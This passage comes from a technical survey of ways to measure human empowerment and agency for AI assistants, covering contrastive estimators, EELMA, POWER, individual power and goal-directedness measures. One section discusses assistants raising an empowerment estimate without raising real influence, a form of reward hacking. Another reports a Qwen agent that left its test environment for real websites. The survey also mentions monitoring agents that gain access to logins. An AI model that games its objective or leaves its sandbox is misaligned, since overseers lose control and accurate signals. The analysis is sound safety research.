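The average of the log ratio, over what the person does and what follows, is the mutual information between the two. For example, suppose the kitchen makes up a tenth of all the later states in the records, and consider only the next step. Once the person in the hall has pushed the kitchen door, the kitchen is certain, so the first score is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, leaving aside the constant. Before anyone knows which of the four doors the person will choose, the kitchen has a probability of 1/4, so the second score is $\log_2 2.5 \approx 1.32$ bits. The difference is 2 bits, as it should be. (Both scores also take the assistant's own action into account. In experiments with many obstacles, learning was much worse without it, probably because the assistant's moves then looked like noise.)

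This procedure estimates effective empowerment, so even a perfect estimate would be only a lower bound on strict empowerment, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. An imperfect estimate can be too high or too low because of the terms $c_1$ and $c_2$. Training only compares candidates within the line-up, so adding the same amount to every score for a given situation doesn't affect it. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) writes this added term as a function of the input, so it can vary between situations.

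*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* treats both terms as constants, and constants would not change which policy scores best. This is partly justified, because training also runs the line-up in reverse, with the network picking the situation that led to a given later state. Under ideal conditions, that forces the leftover term to be constant. With limited data and an imperfect network, the term can still vary, which gives the assistant an incentive to steer towards situations where the error raises its score. The paper evaluates its estimator by the rewards that simulated people obtained with the assistant's help, and does not compare the estimates with exact values.

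### Why contrastive estimates stop growing

The line-up score, known as InfoNCE, is a lower bound on mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{e^{f(x,y_1)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f(x,y_k)}}\right].$$

Here $y_1$ is the right answer and $K$ is the number of candidates, usually the batch size (the number of examples the network handles at once). The numerator is one of the $K$ terms in the sum, so the fraction can't exceed $K$ and the estimate can't exceed $\log_2 K$. With 256 candidates, the limit is 8 bits. Even if the network picks the right answer from 256 candidates every time, that doesn't show it could do so from a million. Measuring the 20 bits that the panel of 20 lamps gives a patient would require more than a million candidates.

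*Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) derives this ceiling and notes that it is harmless when the true value is only a few bits. McAllester (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no method can give a high-confidence lower bound larger than about the logarithm of the number of samples, unless it makes assumptions about the distribution. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that the number of samples must therefore grow exponentially with the mutual information.

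The ceiling can make the estimate inaccurate even when a person's influence is small. Suppose the network can almost always pick out the later web page from 256 candidates using only the current page. Knowing which link the person clicked then barely improves its performance, so training does little to correct the estimate, which is the difference between the two scores.

Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, try to estimate the maximum instead of what the current policy achieves, which they say can be a very weak bound on it. Using only existing records, their system learns a fixed number $K$ of distinct ways of behaving, called skills, and measures how well the later state reveals which skill the agent was using. This measure also has a ceiling, $\gamma \log K$, which it reaches in a deterministic world as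 soon as no two skills pass through the same state, however close their paths are. Garg and colleagues add noise to the actions so that only well-separated paths count as different, but the designer has to choose how much noise to use. Their method is meant for exploration, and nobody has yet shown that it works for estimating a person's empowerment.

### Estimating empowerment from text

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) apply the two-score method to AI agents that read and write text. Their algorithm, EELMA, measures the effective empowerment of the agent itself, not of a person it serves. They propose it as a way to evaluate general capability without having to write tasks and marking schemes.

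Text adds a difficulty because the same state can have many descriptions. A method that counts outcomes would treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states. EELMA first uses a pretrained language model to convert each observation and action into a short list of numbers. It adjusts this model during training so that equivalent descriptions produce similar lists. It then trains the two scores with a batch size of 256 and subtracts one from the other.

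Song and colleagues tested EELMA on a gridworld with boxes and on the Tower of Hanoi, both small enough to compute the true values by counting. The rank correlation between estimated and true values was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means identical order. When another language model reworded the observations, the typical error in the gridworld was 0.05 bits for EELMA and 0.30 bits for counting. The results for the Tower of Hanoi are contradictory. In one comparison, EELMA's typical error on reworded text was 0.13 bits, but in another, its average estimate was 0.025 bits when the true average was 0.295.

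In these games, estimated empowerment rose and fell with performance. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, the estimate fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and rewards fell too.

They then tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a set of realistic tasks on copies of websites. In three of the four domains, empowerment had a correlation of between 0.83 and 0.94 with discounted reward, which gives more weight to quicker successes. The fourth domain, online shopping, showed no clear relationship, possibly because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Across all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation was only 0.39, but simple measures of how varied an agent's behaviour was did worse, with the best reaching 0.16.

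The results for the copy of Reddit show how much depends on the choice of performance measure:

| Model | Tasks solved | Discounted reward | Estimated empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 |

The model that solved the most tasks had the lowest empowerment estimate. Even for discounted reward, the match with the estimates comes mostly from GPT-4o's clear lead, since the estimates rank the other two models in the wrong order.

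A fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, did poorly on the Reddit tasks but had an estimate similar to those of GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 40% of its attempts, it had left the test environment for outside websites, including the real Reddit. Something similar happened in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that use software tools. In the airline domain, larger Qwen models had both higher empowerment and higher rewards. In the retail domain, where hardly any attempt succeeded, the smaller models had higher empowerment because they made up various invalid commands and got various error messages back. (The pooled correlation was 0.71, but from only six data points.) As with the lamp panel, the agent's choice of command really does determine which error message appears, so even a perfect estimator would count it as influence.

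EELMA may be more useful for monitoring. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from one of the websites, so the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o with a short memory did this in 137 of 182 attempts. EELMA's average estimate was 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.09 when it typed invalid ones. The negative value is an error, since true mutual information is never below zero. A monitor could use jumps in the estimate to flag moments when an agent gains access to something important, without needing a list of those moments in advance.

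### Raising the estimate without raising the person's influence

Goodhart's law applies to these estimates too. An assistant that maximises an estimate of empowerment will look for actions that raise the estimate, including those that change only its error without changing actual empowerment.

This can happen even if the estimate is a valid lower bound. Consider again the network that can't tell the study from the workshop and estimates 1.5 bits for a person with four open doors. If the assistant switches on a lamp in the workshop, the network can tell the two rooms apart, and the estimate rises to 2 bits. But the person has gained no influence, because they can reach the same four rooms as before. To be sure that an action had increased someone's influence, the designer would need a lower bound after the action that was higher than an upper bound before it. Upper bounds exist, such as the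 entropy of the person's next action, which *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* uses for code, but they are often loose. Here, the entropy of the person's choice is 2 bits from the start, so no later estimate could prove an improvement.

The other estimators leave more room for illusory gains. An assistant trained on the variance of end states could increase that variance by making the floor slippery. One trained on the difference of two scores could steer towards situations where the leftover terms are large. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also warns of reward hacking when an assistant can restrict the information in its own observations. Its system keeps retraining the scores on new experience, which should correct errors about situations the assistant often visits, but the paper gives no guarantee that errors are corrected as fast as the assistant finds them.

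Neither Du and colleagues nor *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* bounds the gap between the estimate and the person's actual influence. The shortfall in the guessing method's bound has an exact expression, but computing it requires the true probabilities, which the method was designed to do without. Song and colleagues state that their estimate is accurate when the two leftover terms cancel on average, and acknowledge that training on finite batches does not guarantee this. The theorem relating effective empowerment to a person's reward applies to the true quantity, so it does not cover an assistant that has learned to raise an estimate.

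## Power as the ability to reach goals

Under channel capacity, the lamps count for more than a patient's treatment switch. One response is to count the goals a person can reach instead of bits of influence. Measures that do this differ in what counts as a goal and in their assumptions about how well the person will pursue it.

### Counting reachable states

The simplest approach treats every state as a possible goal and counts the states that a person has some chance of occupying after $n$ steps. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) call this count *discrete choice* in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*. These chances depend on the person's actual policy, so someone who always goes to the kitchen has a discrete choice of 1 even if four doors are open.

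The count is hard to compute in large worlds, and it gives a one-in-a-million outcome the same weight as a likely one. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore also use *entropic choice*, the entropy of the later state, $H(S')$. In a deterministic world this equals effective empowerment. In a noisy world it is higher by $H(S'|A)$, so it counts randomness as choice, as the variance of end states does. The version that requires the least computation, *immediate choice*, is the entropy of the person's next action. It is zero when the person knows exactly what to do.

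They trained helpers to maximise these quantities for another agent, the leader. In one grid world the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. In another, the apple lay at the end of a corridor and the helper only had to keep out of the way. Helpers that looked far enough ahead, and gave later choice enough weight, did the right thing in both. With a short horizon, the helper in the second world stood in the entrance to the corridor and kept the leader away from the apple, because a dead end offers few places to go. (The variance method of Du and colleagues did no better: at none of the three horizons tested did it both open the door and leave the corridor clear.)

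In a more complex chase game, three helpers that maximised the leader's immediate choice protected it from pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect this is because choice gave the helpers feedback at every step, whereas the reward changed mainly when the leader was caught. The results are encouraging for such a crude proxy, but the blocked corridor shows that counting states ignores differences in their value, since the cell with the apple counted for no more than an empty one.

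### Averaging over reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replace the count of states with an average over reward functions. Their measure, POWER, is the average value that an optimal agent could obtain from a state:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

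Here $\mathcal D$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total discounted reward available from $s$ under reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front turns the total, which would usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1, into an average per step.

Suppose each room off the hall has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the person stays for good in whichever room they enter. A person acting optimally picks the best open room, so POWER is the expected value of the highest reward among the open rooms. That is 1/2 with one door open, 2/3 with two and 4/5 with four.

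POWER also accounts for the states an agent passes through along the way. For example, suppose two restaurants each serve two starters and two desserts. In the first, diners choose each course separately, and in the second, the choice of starter fixes the dessert. If the state records only the dish on the table, empowerment is 1 bit at either course in both restaurants. POWER is higher in the first, where a diner can have both the best starter and the best dessert. Turner and colleagues use two environments with this structure to argue for their measure, though they accept that a version of empowerment defined over whole trajectories might handle such cases.

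The lamps are still a problem if every state gets its own independent reward. Any of the $2^{20}$ lamp patterns could then have the highest reward, so control of the panel alone gives a POWER of almost 1, while control of the treatment switch alone gives 2/3. The lamps stop counting only if the designer picks a distribution whose reward functions ignore them. Turner and colleagues point out that some distributions give the highest POWER to a state the agent can never leave. Their theorems on power-seeking avoid relying on a single distribution by comparing states across all the ways of rearranging the rewards, but an assistant that maximises someone's POWER would need a particular one.

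Another problem is that POWER assumes optimal play. Everyone counts as able to win the lottery, because some policy picks the winning ticket. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues propose replacing the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows for each reward function. Their example is a world with five possible end states, two of which can each be reached only by a single action among an astronomical number of others. With rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2, an agent that can find the three easy end states has 3/4, and one that can find all five has 5/6. Under this definition, people can gain power by learning, even if the world around them doesn't change. But computing it requires a model of what the person knows and how they act.

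### Goal-attainment capability

The measure in Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper takes such a model as an input. In their framework a goal $g$ is a set of states, namely those in which some statement is true, such as "the person is in the workshop". *Goal-attainment capability* measures how well the person would do if they pursued that goal:

$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g,\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a final state outside } g,\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

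The expectation is over the possible next states, given the assistant's policy, how this person would act in pursuit of $g$, and how other people act on average over their own possible goals. Capability is therefore the discounted probability of reaching the goal. With γ = 0.9, a person one step from the workshop has a capability of 0.9 if the door always opens. If the door jams half the time and they get one attempt, their capability is 0.45. If they can keep trying, then $C = 0.9\,(0.5 + 0.5\,C)$, which gives about 0.82.

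*Individual power* combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1.$$

Without discounting, a person who can reach any one of $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. The exponent ζ determines how strongly the measure penalizes unreliability. At ζ = 2, four goals with a 50% chance each count as much as one certain goal, and at ζ = 3, eight such goals do.

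Channel capacity treats noise differently. The following values assume no discounting, ζ = 2 and a person who makes no mistakes, and they count only the rooms as goals:

| Situation | Capacity (bits) | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Two doors, each leading to a known room | 1 | 1 |
| Two doors, each leading by coin toss to one of two rooms, four rooms in all | 1 | 0 |
| A switch between two rooms that misfires 10% of the time | 0.53 | 0.70 |
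| Four doors, each leading to a random one of four rooms | 0 | −2 |

In the second row, the person chooses which of two coins to toss. Each coin leads to a different pair of rooms, so the choice can always be inferred from the outcome, and capacity is 1 bit. But the person has at most a 50% chance of reaching any given room, so the four squared capabilities add up to only 1, the same as for a single certain outcome.

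Individual power also depends on what the person understands. The switch that always does the opposite of its label gives 1 bit of individual power only to someone who knows it is reversed. Someone who trusts the label never gets the room they want, so neither room adds anything to their total.

### What the axioms settle

Heitzig and Potham derive much of this from axioms. For capability, they require that it depend only on the probabilities of what happens, and that it be 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach and 1 exactly when the goal already holds. Before then, it must depend only on the distribution of capabilities one step later and rise continuously with them. If two situations share a possible next state with the same probability, that state must not affect which situation ranks higher. Their Proposition 1 proves that, outside the goal and the final states, capability must then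 have the form

$$C_g(s) = F\left(\mathbb{E}\left[f(C_g(s'))\right]\right)$$

for some continuous, increasing functions $f$ and $F$, with $F(f(0)) = 0$ and $F(f(1)) < 1$. The second condition means that delay always has a cost. The axioms do not determine $f$ and $F$ any further. Heitzig and Potham choose $f(x) = x$ and $F(x) = \gamma x$ because they are the simplest functions that work, and they consider this more honest than adding axioms that would be hard to defend.

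Proposition 2 does the same for individual power, and here the axioms force more of the formula:

| Requirement | What it forces |
|---|---|
| Power depends only on how many goals have each level of capability, rises with each capability, and ignores both unreachable goals and goals that do not differ between the states under comparison | $F\left(\sum_g f(C_g)\right)$ for increasing functions $f$ and $F$ |
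| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | $f$ curves upwards |
| Discounting every capability equally never changes which of two states ranks higher | $f(x)$ is proportional to $x^{\zeta}$, with ζ > 1 |
| The power in two unrelated situations adds up | $F$ is a logarithm |

The base of the logarithm only sets the unit, but the value of ζ is a judgement. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 partly for its symmetry. A person who fully controls which of $k$ outcomes occurs has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. If chance alone decides, the formula gives $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$, which is the negative of that value only when ζ = 2. This symmetry is mathematically neat, but it isn't evidence of how much people value reliability.

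It also conflicts with another part of their theory. The proof of Proposition 2 relies on *coverage*, the requirement that every state belong to at least one goal. Under coverage, the person's current state always satisfies some goal, so the sum is at least 1 and power is never negative. The symmetry argument depends on negative values, so it applies only to a version without coverage. The figures in the table of doors and switches also apply only to that version. If "being in the hall" is added as a goal that already holds, the order stays the same, but the two known rooms score 1.58 bits and the two coin tosses score 1 bit.

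Proposition 1 allows different choices of $f$ and $F$, and the choice affects whether certain outcomes score higher than uncertain ones. The functions $f(x) = x^2$ and $F(x) = \gamma\sqrt{x}$ also satisfy its conditions. With these functions, a 50% chance of reaching a goal at the next step would give a capability of 0.71 instead of 0.5, ignoring discounting. At ζ = 2, the squaring would cancel the square root, and the two coin tosses would score the same 1 bit as the two known rooms. Heitzig and Potham use this comparison to illustrate their second requirement on power. But the requirement is about capabilities, not probabilities, so the preference for certain outcomes follows only once they have chosen the simplest $f$ and $F$.

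The 2026 paper relies more on axioms than its predecessor did. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, used nearly the same formula under the name "ICCEA power" (for "informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous"). They chose the exponent form for its convenient effect on the assistant's policy and called the logarithm somewhat arbitrary. The states that made up a goal had to be unreachable from one another, and power could be negative. The 2025 paper also assumed that people act partly from habit and partly as Boltzmann-rational planners, and that they expect the assistant to take the worst action it has not ruled out. This pessimistic assumption was meant to encourage the assistant to make commitments, not to be realistic. The 2026 paper works with any model of how people pursue goals. It also drops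 the earlier paper's one experiment, a small gridworld in which the assistant learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside.

### How power and capacity bound each other

Proposition 3 relates individual power to channel capacity in a one-step world. It assumes that the person makes a single choice, that each possible outcome is a separate goal, and that the person always takes the action most likely to achieve the goal. At ζ = 1, individual power is then at least as large as capacity. For larger ζ, it is at least as large as

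$$\max_{p(a)}\left[I(A;S') - (\zeta-1)\,H(S'|A)\right],$$

which is capacity with a penalty for noise. For the two coin tosses at ζ = 2, this comes to 1 − 1 = 0, which equals their individual power. Proposition 3 does not put individual power at ζ = 2 above ordinary capacity, and in the table it is higher for the misfiring switch and lower for the coin tosses.

The proposition holds only under narrow conditions. It leaves out coverage, and the inequality can fail when people make mistakes, because mistakes lower individual power but do not change capacity. Heitzig and Potham only conjecture that something similar holds for interactions of more than one step.

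Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a bound in the other direction that covers many steps and imperfect people. They assume that no course of events satisfies two goals at once and that no goal holds at the start, which is the opposite of coverage. Their bound uses a third quantity, *goal revelation*, which is the number of bits an observer would learn about the person's goal from watching what happens, if the observer initially considers all the goals equally likely. High individual power guarantees a minimum of goal revelation because an observer can guess the goal from what the person achieves. Capacity is at least as large as goal revelation because the goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. For example, if a person can reach either of two goals 90% of the time, goal revelation and capacity are both at least 0.53 bits.

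Neither guarantee holds in reverse. In one of their examples, the person has three moves and four possible goals. An assistant can activate a board of seven useless switches, which gives a capacity of 9 bits but leaves every goal out of reach, or it can let the person reach any goal they choose, which gives a capacity of 3.7 bits. Goal revelation fails when someone rewires an interface so that each request produces the result meant for a different request. An observer can still work out what the person wanted, so revelation stays the same, but the person's success rate drops from 90% to zero.

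Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random one-step environments with 50 states each. They removed both of these problems by making every outcome a goal and assuming perfect choices. The rank correlation between capacity and the minimum guaranteed by individual power (which rises and falls with individual power) still averaged only 0.58, and it fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew. An assistant that picks states by capacity would therefore often pick differently from one that uses individual power, even without a board of useless switches.

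### Human error and the size of a menu

With capacity, an extra option never hurts. With individual power it can, if the person makes mistakes. Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 7 considers a Boltzmann-rational person who chooses from $k$ options, each of which achieves a different goal. The person picks the right one with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$, so

$$I = \log_2 k - \zeta\log_2\frac{e^{\beta}+k-1}{e^{\beta}}.$$

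The first term grows with the number of options, and the second subtracts more as mistakes become likelier. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best menu size of

$$k^* \approx \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}.$$

For β = 2 and ζ = 2 this is 6.4, or about six options:

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Capacity (bits) | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.00 | 0.63 |
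| 6 | 60% | 2.58 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 28% | 4.32 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 7% | 6.64 | −1.05 |

An assistant with this objective also has a reason to organise options well. A flat list of 36 options gives this person 0.13 bits, but six categories of six give 2.19 bits if there is no penalty for delay, because each of the two choices is easier.

The limit on menu size, which Heitzig and Potham present as a way to avoid overwhelming people, comes as much from the preference for reliability as from human error. At ζ = 1, which removes that preference, the same error-prone person would gain power from every added option. Suppose a person might want any of 20 equally likely things. With all 20 on the menu, they get what they want 28% of the time. If the assistant cuts the menu to six, they succeed 60% of the time when their option is still there, but it is there only 30% of the time, so their overall chance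 drops to 18%. The shorter menu still scores higher because the measure ranks a few reliable options above many unreliable ones. People may share that preference, since long menus are tiring, but the model doesn't include the effort of choosing.

### Who lists the goals

Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list of goals from what large language models have learned about people, so that nobody has to collect data on a particular person's goals. The choice of list has a large effect on how much power the measure assigns. Suppose the list includes the workshop once but the kitchen 16 times, once for each dish the person might make there. A person who can reach only the kitchen then has 4 bits of power, and one who can reach only the workshop has 0. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such differences in detail leave the measure open to distortion and manipulation.

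As an alternative, they suggest making every state a goal, which removes the need for a separate list. But this brings back the problem with the lamps, since each pattern of lamps is then a goal. It also makes power depend on how detailed the assistant's model of the world is. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham had advised against using single states as goals, partly because the resulting list would work poorly whenever someone refined the model.

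Some goals depend on everything that happens along the way rather than on a single moment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example of never entering a certain room. The formula can handle such goals if each state includes a record of its history, but the number of states then grows enormously.

Even with an agreed list of goals, the first requirement in Proposition 2 makes all goals count equally. For some important goals this does little harm. Staying alive may be a single entry, but nearly every other goal depends on it, so an assistant that protects the total will protect the person's life. It does more harm for freedom from pain, because a person in moderate pain can still reach most other goals on a long list. The assistant would accept the pain in exchange for two new options of almost any kind. Giving some goals more weight would fix this, but someone would have to decide which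 goals matter more.

### Where the model of behaviour comes from

A person's capability depends on what they would do if they had each goal, including goals they have never had. Watching someone go to the kitchen every day doesn't show how they would look for a way out through the cellar. Heitzig and Potham take the model of behaviour as given; their example, from their earlier paper, mixes habit with Boltzmann-rational choice. The rationality parameter β can vary from state to state, which gives the assistant a reason to put people in situations where they decide well.

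Small errors in this model can have large effects because the best menu size grows exponentially with β. At ζ = 2, the best size is about two options for β = 1, six for β = 2 and 19 for β = 3. An assistant that underestimates people will withhold options they could have handled, while one that overestimates them will treat a long, confusing menu as a gain.

Training might also encourage the second error. If training can influence the assistant's model of people, a model that exaggerates their competence will raise measured power without changing what they can do. Heitzig and Potham warn of this kind of "wishful thinking" in both the choice of goals and the model of behaviour, and call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

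## Measures of agency and goal-directedness

Individual power depends on what a person would do to pursue each goal, so measuring it requires assuming that the person is an agent, a system that steers events towards goals. Designers can safely assume this about people but not about every machine, so anyone who wants to limit the power of AI systems with goals of their own needs a way to recognise such systems. It would be convenient if empowerment could also be used to recognise them.

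*Active Inference* proposes that empowerment can distinguish degrees of agency. The paper considers autonomy and goal-directedness insufficient for agency. It instead requires actions that rest on beliefs and desires, follow rationally from a model of the world, and have causes an observer can trace inside the system. Its example is a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze that can go left or right, towards cheese or an electric shock, or look at a cue first. The paper varies the agent's internal model to produce versions with zero, intermediate and high agency, and uses empowerment to tell them apart. But the designer of such an agent writes its beliefs and preferences into it, so the example doesn't test whether empowerment can detect that they exist.

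For example, suppose a thermostat can turn a heater on or off, and this alone determines whether the room is warm an hour later. The thermostat has 1 bit of empowerment, and it would still have 1 bit if someone replaced its sensor with a coin toss. Effective empowerment does depend on how the device behaves, but it ranks the two devices in the wrong order. In a cold room, the working thermostat always turns the heater on, so its effective empowerment is 0, while the coin-tossing one has 1 bit.

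A thrown stone has no alternative actions, so it scores 0 on both measures. A language-model agent with a web browser can bring about a vast number of outcomes, but so can a program that types random commands. Because empowerment measures how much a system could do, detecting goals requires examining its actual behavior.

### Goal or mechanism

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People explain some things mechanically and others by their beliefs and desires, depending on which works better. Orseau and colleagues turn this into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs $x$ and outputs $y$, gives "agent" and "device" equal odds to begin with, and applies Bayes' rule:

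$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y|x)}{M_g(y|x)+M_d(y|x)}.$$

Here $M_d(y|x)$ is the probability of the outputs if the system is a device, averaged over many possible input-output rules. $M_g(y|x)$ is their probability if the system is pursuing a goal, averaged over many possible goals. In the most general version, rules and goals with shorter descriptions get more weight.

A falling stone is a device by this standard, because Newton's laws predict the curve of its path and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is clearly an agent, even when it reacts to each position without looking ahead, because "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than the huge list of numbers that describes the network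 mechanically. A language-model agent that repairs software would presumably also count as an agent, provided the observer's list of goals includes the one it is pursuing.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving through a small grid with four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. An agent heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. In the table, lower numbers mean a better explanation, and each unit of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7:

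| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with 92% probability |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |

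The clumsy route counts as stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because it is longer and the balloon is hard to reach. The final verdict depends on whether the observer assumes that goals are fixed. The figure of 30.3 comes from a model in which agents sometimes change goals. With fixed goals, the figure rises to 92.1, and the same path looks like the work of a device.

### Would it act differently in a different world?

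*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to this method. First, when a system has only a few possible behaviours, the description of its behaviour is already very short, so a goal can't shorten it. Second, the method considers only what the system does, so it can attribute a goal to something that serves that goal only by luck. A stone that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

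"Discovering Agents" builds on this contrast and defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. Its example is a mouse on ice that can run left or right. The mouse ends up where it intended 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so running right gets the cheese 70% of the time and running left 30%. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that has learned of the change will run left. It will also run left if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side.

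Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure. The experimenter changes one causal relationship at a time, lets the system learn about the change, and checks whether its decision rule shifts. To find out what the mouse wants, the experimenter can make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse's choice then no longer depends on how slippery the ice is, which shows that its position was only a means to the cheese. The experimenter can also remove all the effects of the mouse's choice. If the decision rule still responded to changes in the world, the procedure would not classify the choice as a decision, because the response could not be aimed at any result.

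Theorem 1 proves that the procedure correctly identifies every decision, every goal and the agent to which each belongs. It requires that:

- agents respond optimally to every change;
- agents break ties consistently;
- only decisions adapt to changes in this purposeful way;
- the experimenter can impose any relationship between a variable and its causes;
- each agent's decisions affect its own goals, and the resulting groups of decisions and goals don't overlap.

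Assistance games violate the last condition because the person and the assistant share a reward. Kenton and colleagues show that their procedure then identifies a single agent that makes both the person's and the assistant's decisions. This would be a serious error in a safety objective that has to protect the person's power from the assistant.

An installed thermostat isn't an agent under this definition, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, since the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the frozen policy it produces generally isn't.

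A language-model agent is harder to classify. Its weights stay the same while it works, which suggests that it is a frozen policy. But if it reads a message saying that the "archive" button now deletes files, it may well stop pressing the button, which looks like the adaptation the definition requires. Whether its policy has changed depends on what "policy" means. It has changed if the policy is the way the agent uses the button, but not if the policy is the rule that turns any text into an action, because the message is then just another input to that rule.

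This definition is useful for safety because it separates influence that a system happens to have from influence that it exerts for a purpose. For example, researchers had proposed a recommender system that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks, and concluded that it would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues found that this depends on where the model comes from. If the model learns from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommended content will change its predictions, and therefore the recommender's policy. The recommender is then adapting to how its content shifts opinions, which is evidence that it influences them for a purpose.

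### Scoring behaviour against a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. Given a utility function $U$, which scores outcomes, the calculation has three steps:

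1. List every level of average utility that some policy could achieve.
2. For each level, find the most random policy that achieves it. Call the set of these policies $\Pi_U$. It covers every degree of competence, from perfect through random to perfectly wrong.
3. Find the policy in $\Pi_U$ that best predicts the system's actual policy $\pi$, and subtract the accuracy of a uniform guess.

In symbols,

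$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log_2\pi'(D\mid \text{Pa}_D)-\log_2\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right],$$

where $D$ runs over the system's decisions, $|D|$ is the number of options in each, and $\text{Pa}_D$ is the information available at that point. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms. Base 2 gives the answer in bits.)

A mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. For a single decision, the policies in $\Pi_U$ are Boltzmann-rational, and the one with β ≈ 0.69 matches the mouse's behaviour exactly. Its average log-probability is $0.8\log_2 0.8+0.2\log_2 0.2\approx-0.72$, compared with −1 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores 0.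 A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because failing so consistently is not accidental. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" proves that maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) does not depend on the scale of the utility function and lies between 0 and the sum of $\log_2|D|$ over all decisions. Proposition 3.3 shows that MEG is 0 if no decision has any causal effect on the utility. Every policy then achieves the same average utility, and the most random policy that achieves it is the uniform one, so $\Pi_U$ contains no policy that predicts the decisions better than a uniform guess.

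A thermostat that chooses correctly between on and off once an hour, given the room's temperature, scores 24 bits a day. If someone disconnects the heater, its score for controlling the temperature falls to 0, even if it keeps switching on and off as before. A stone that can only fall scores $\log_2 1=0$ bits, but if an observer models its direction as a choice between up and down, it scores 1 bit for apparent goal-directedness toward the ground.

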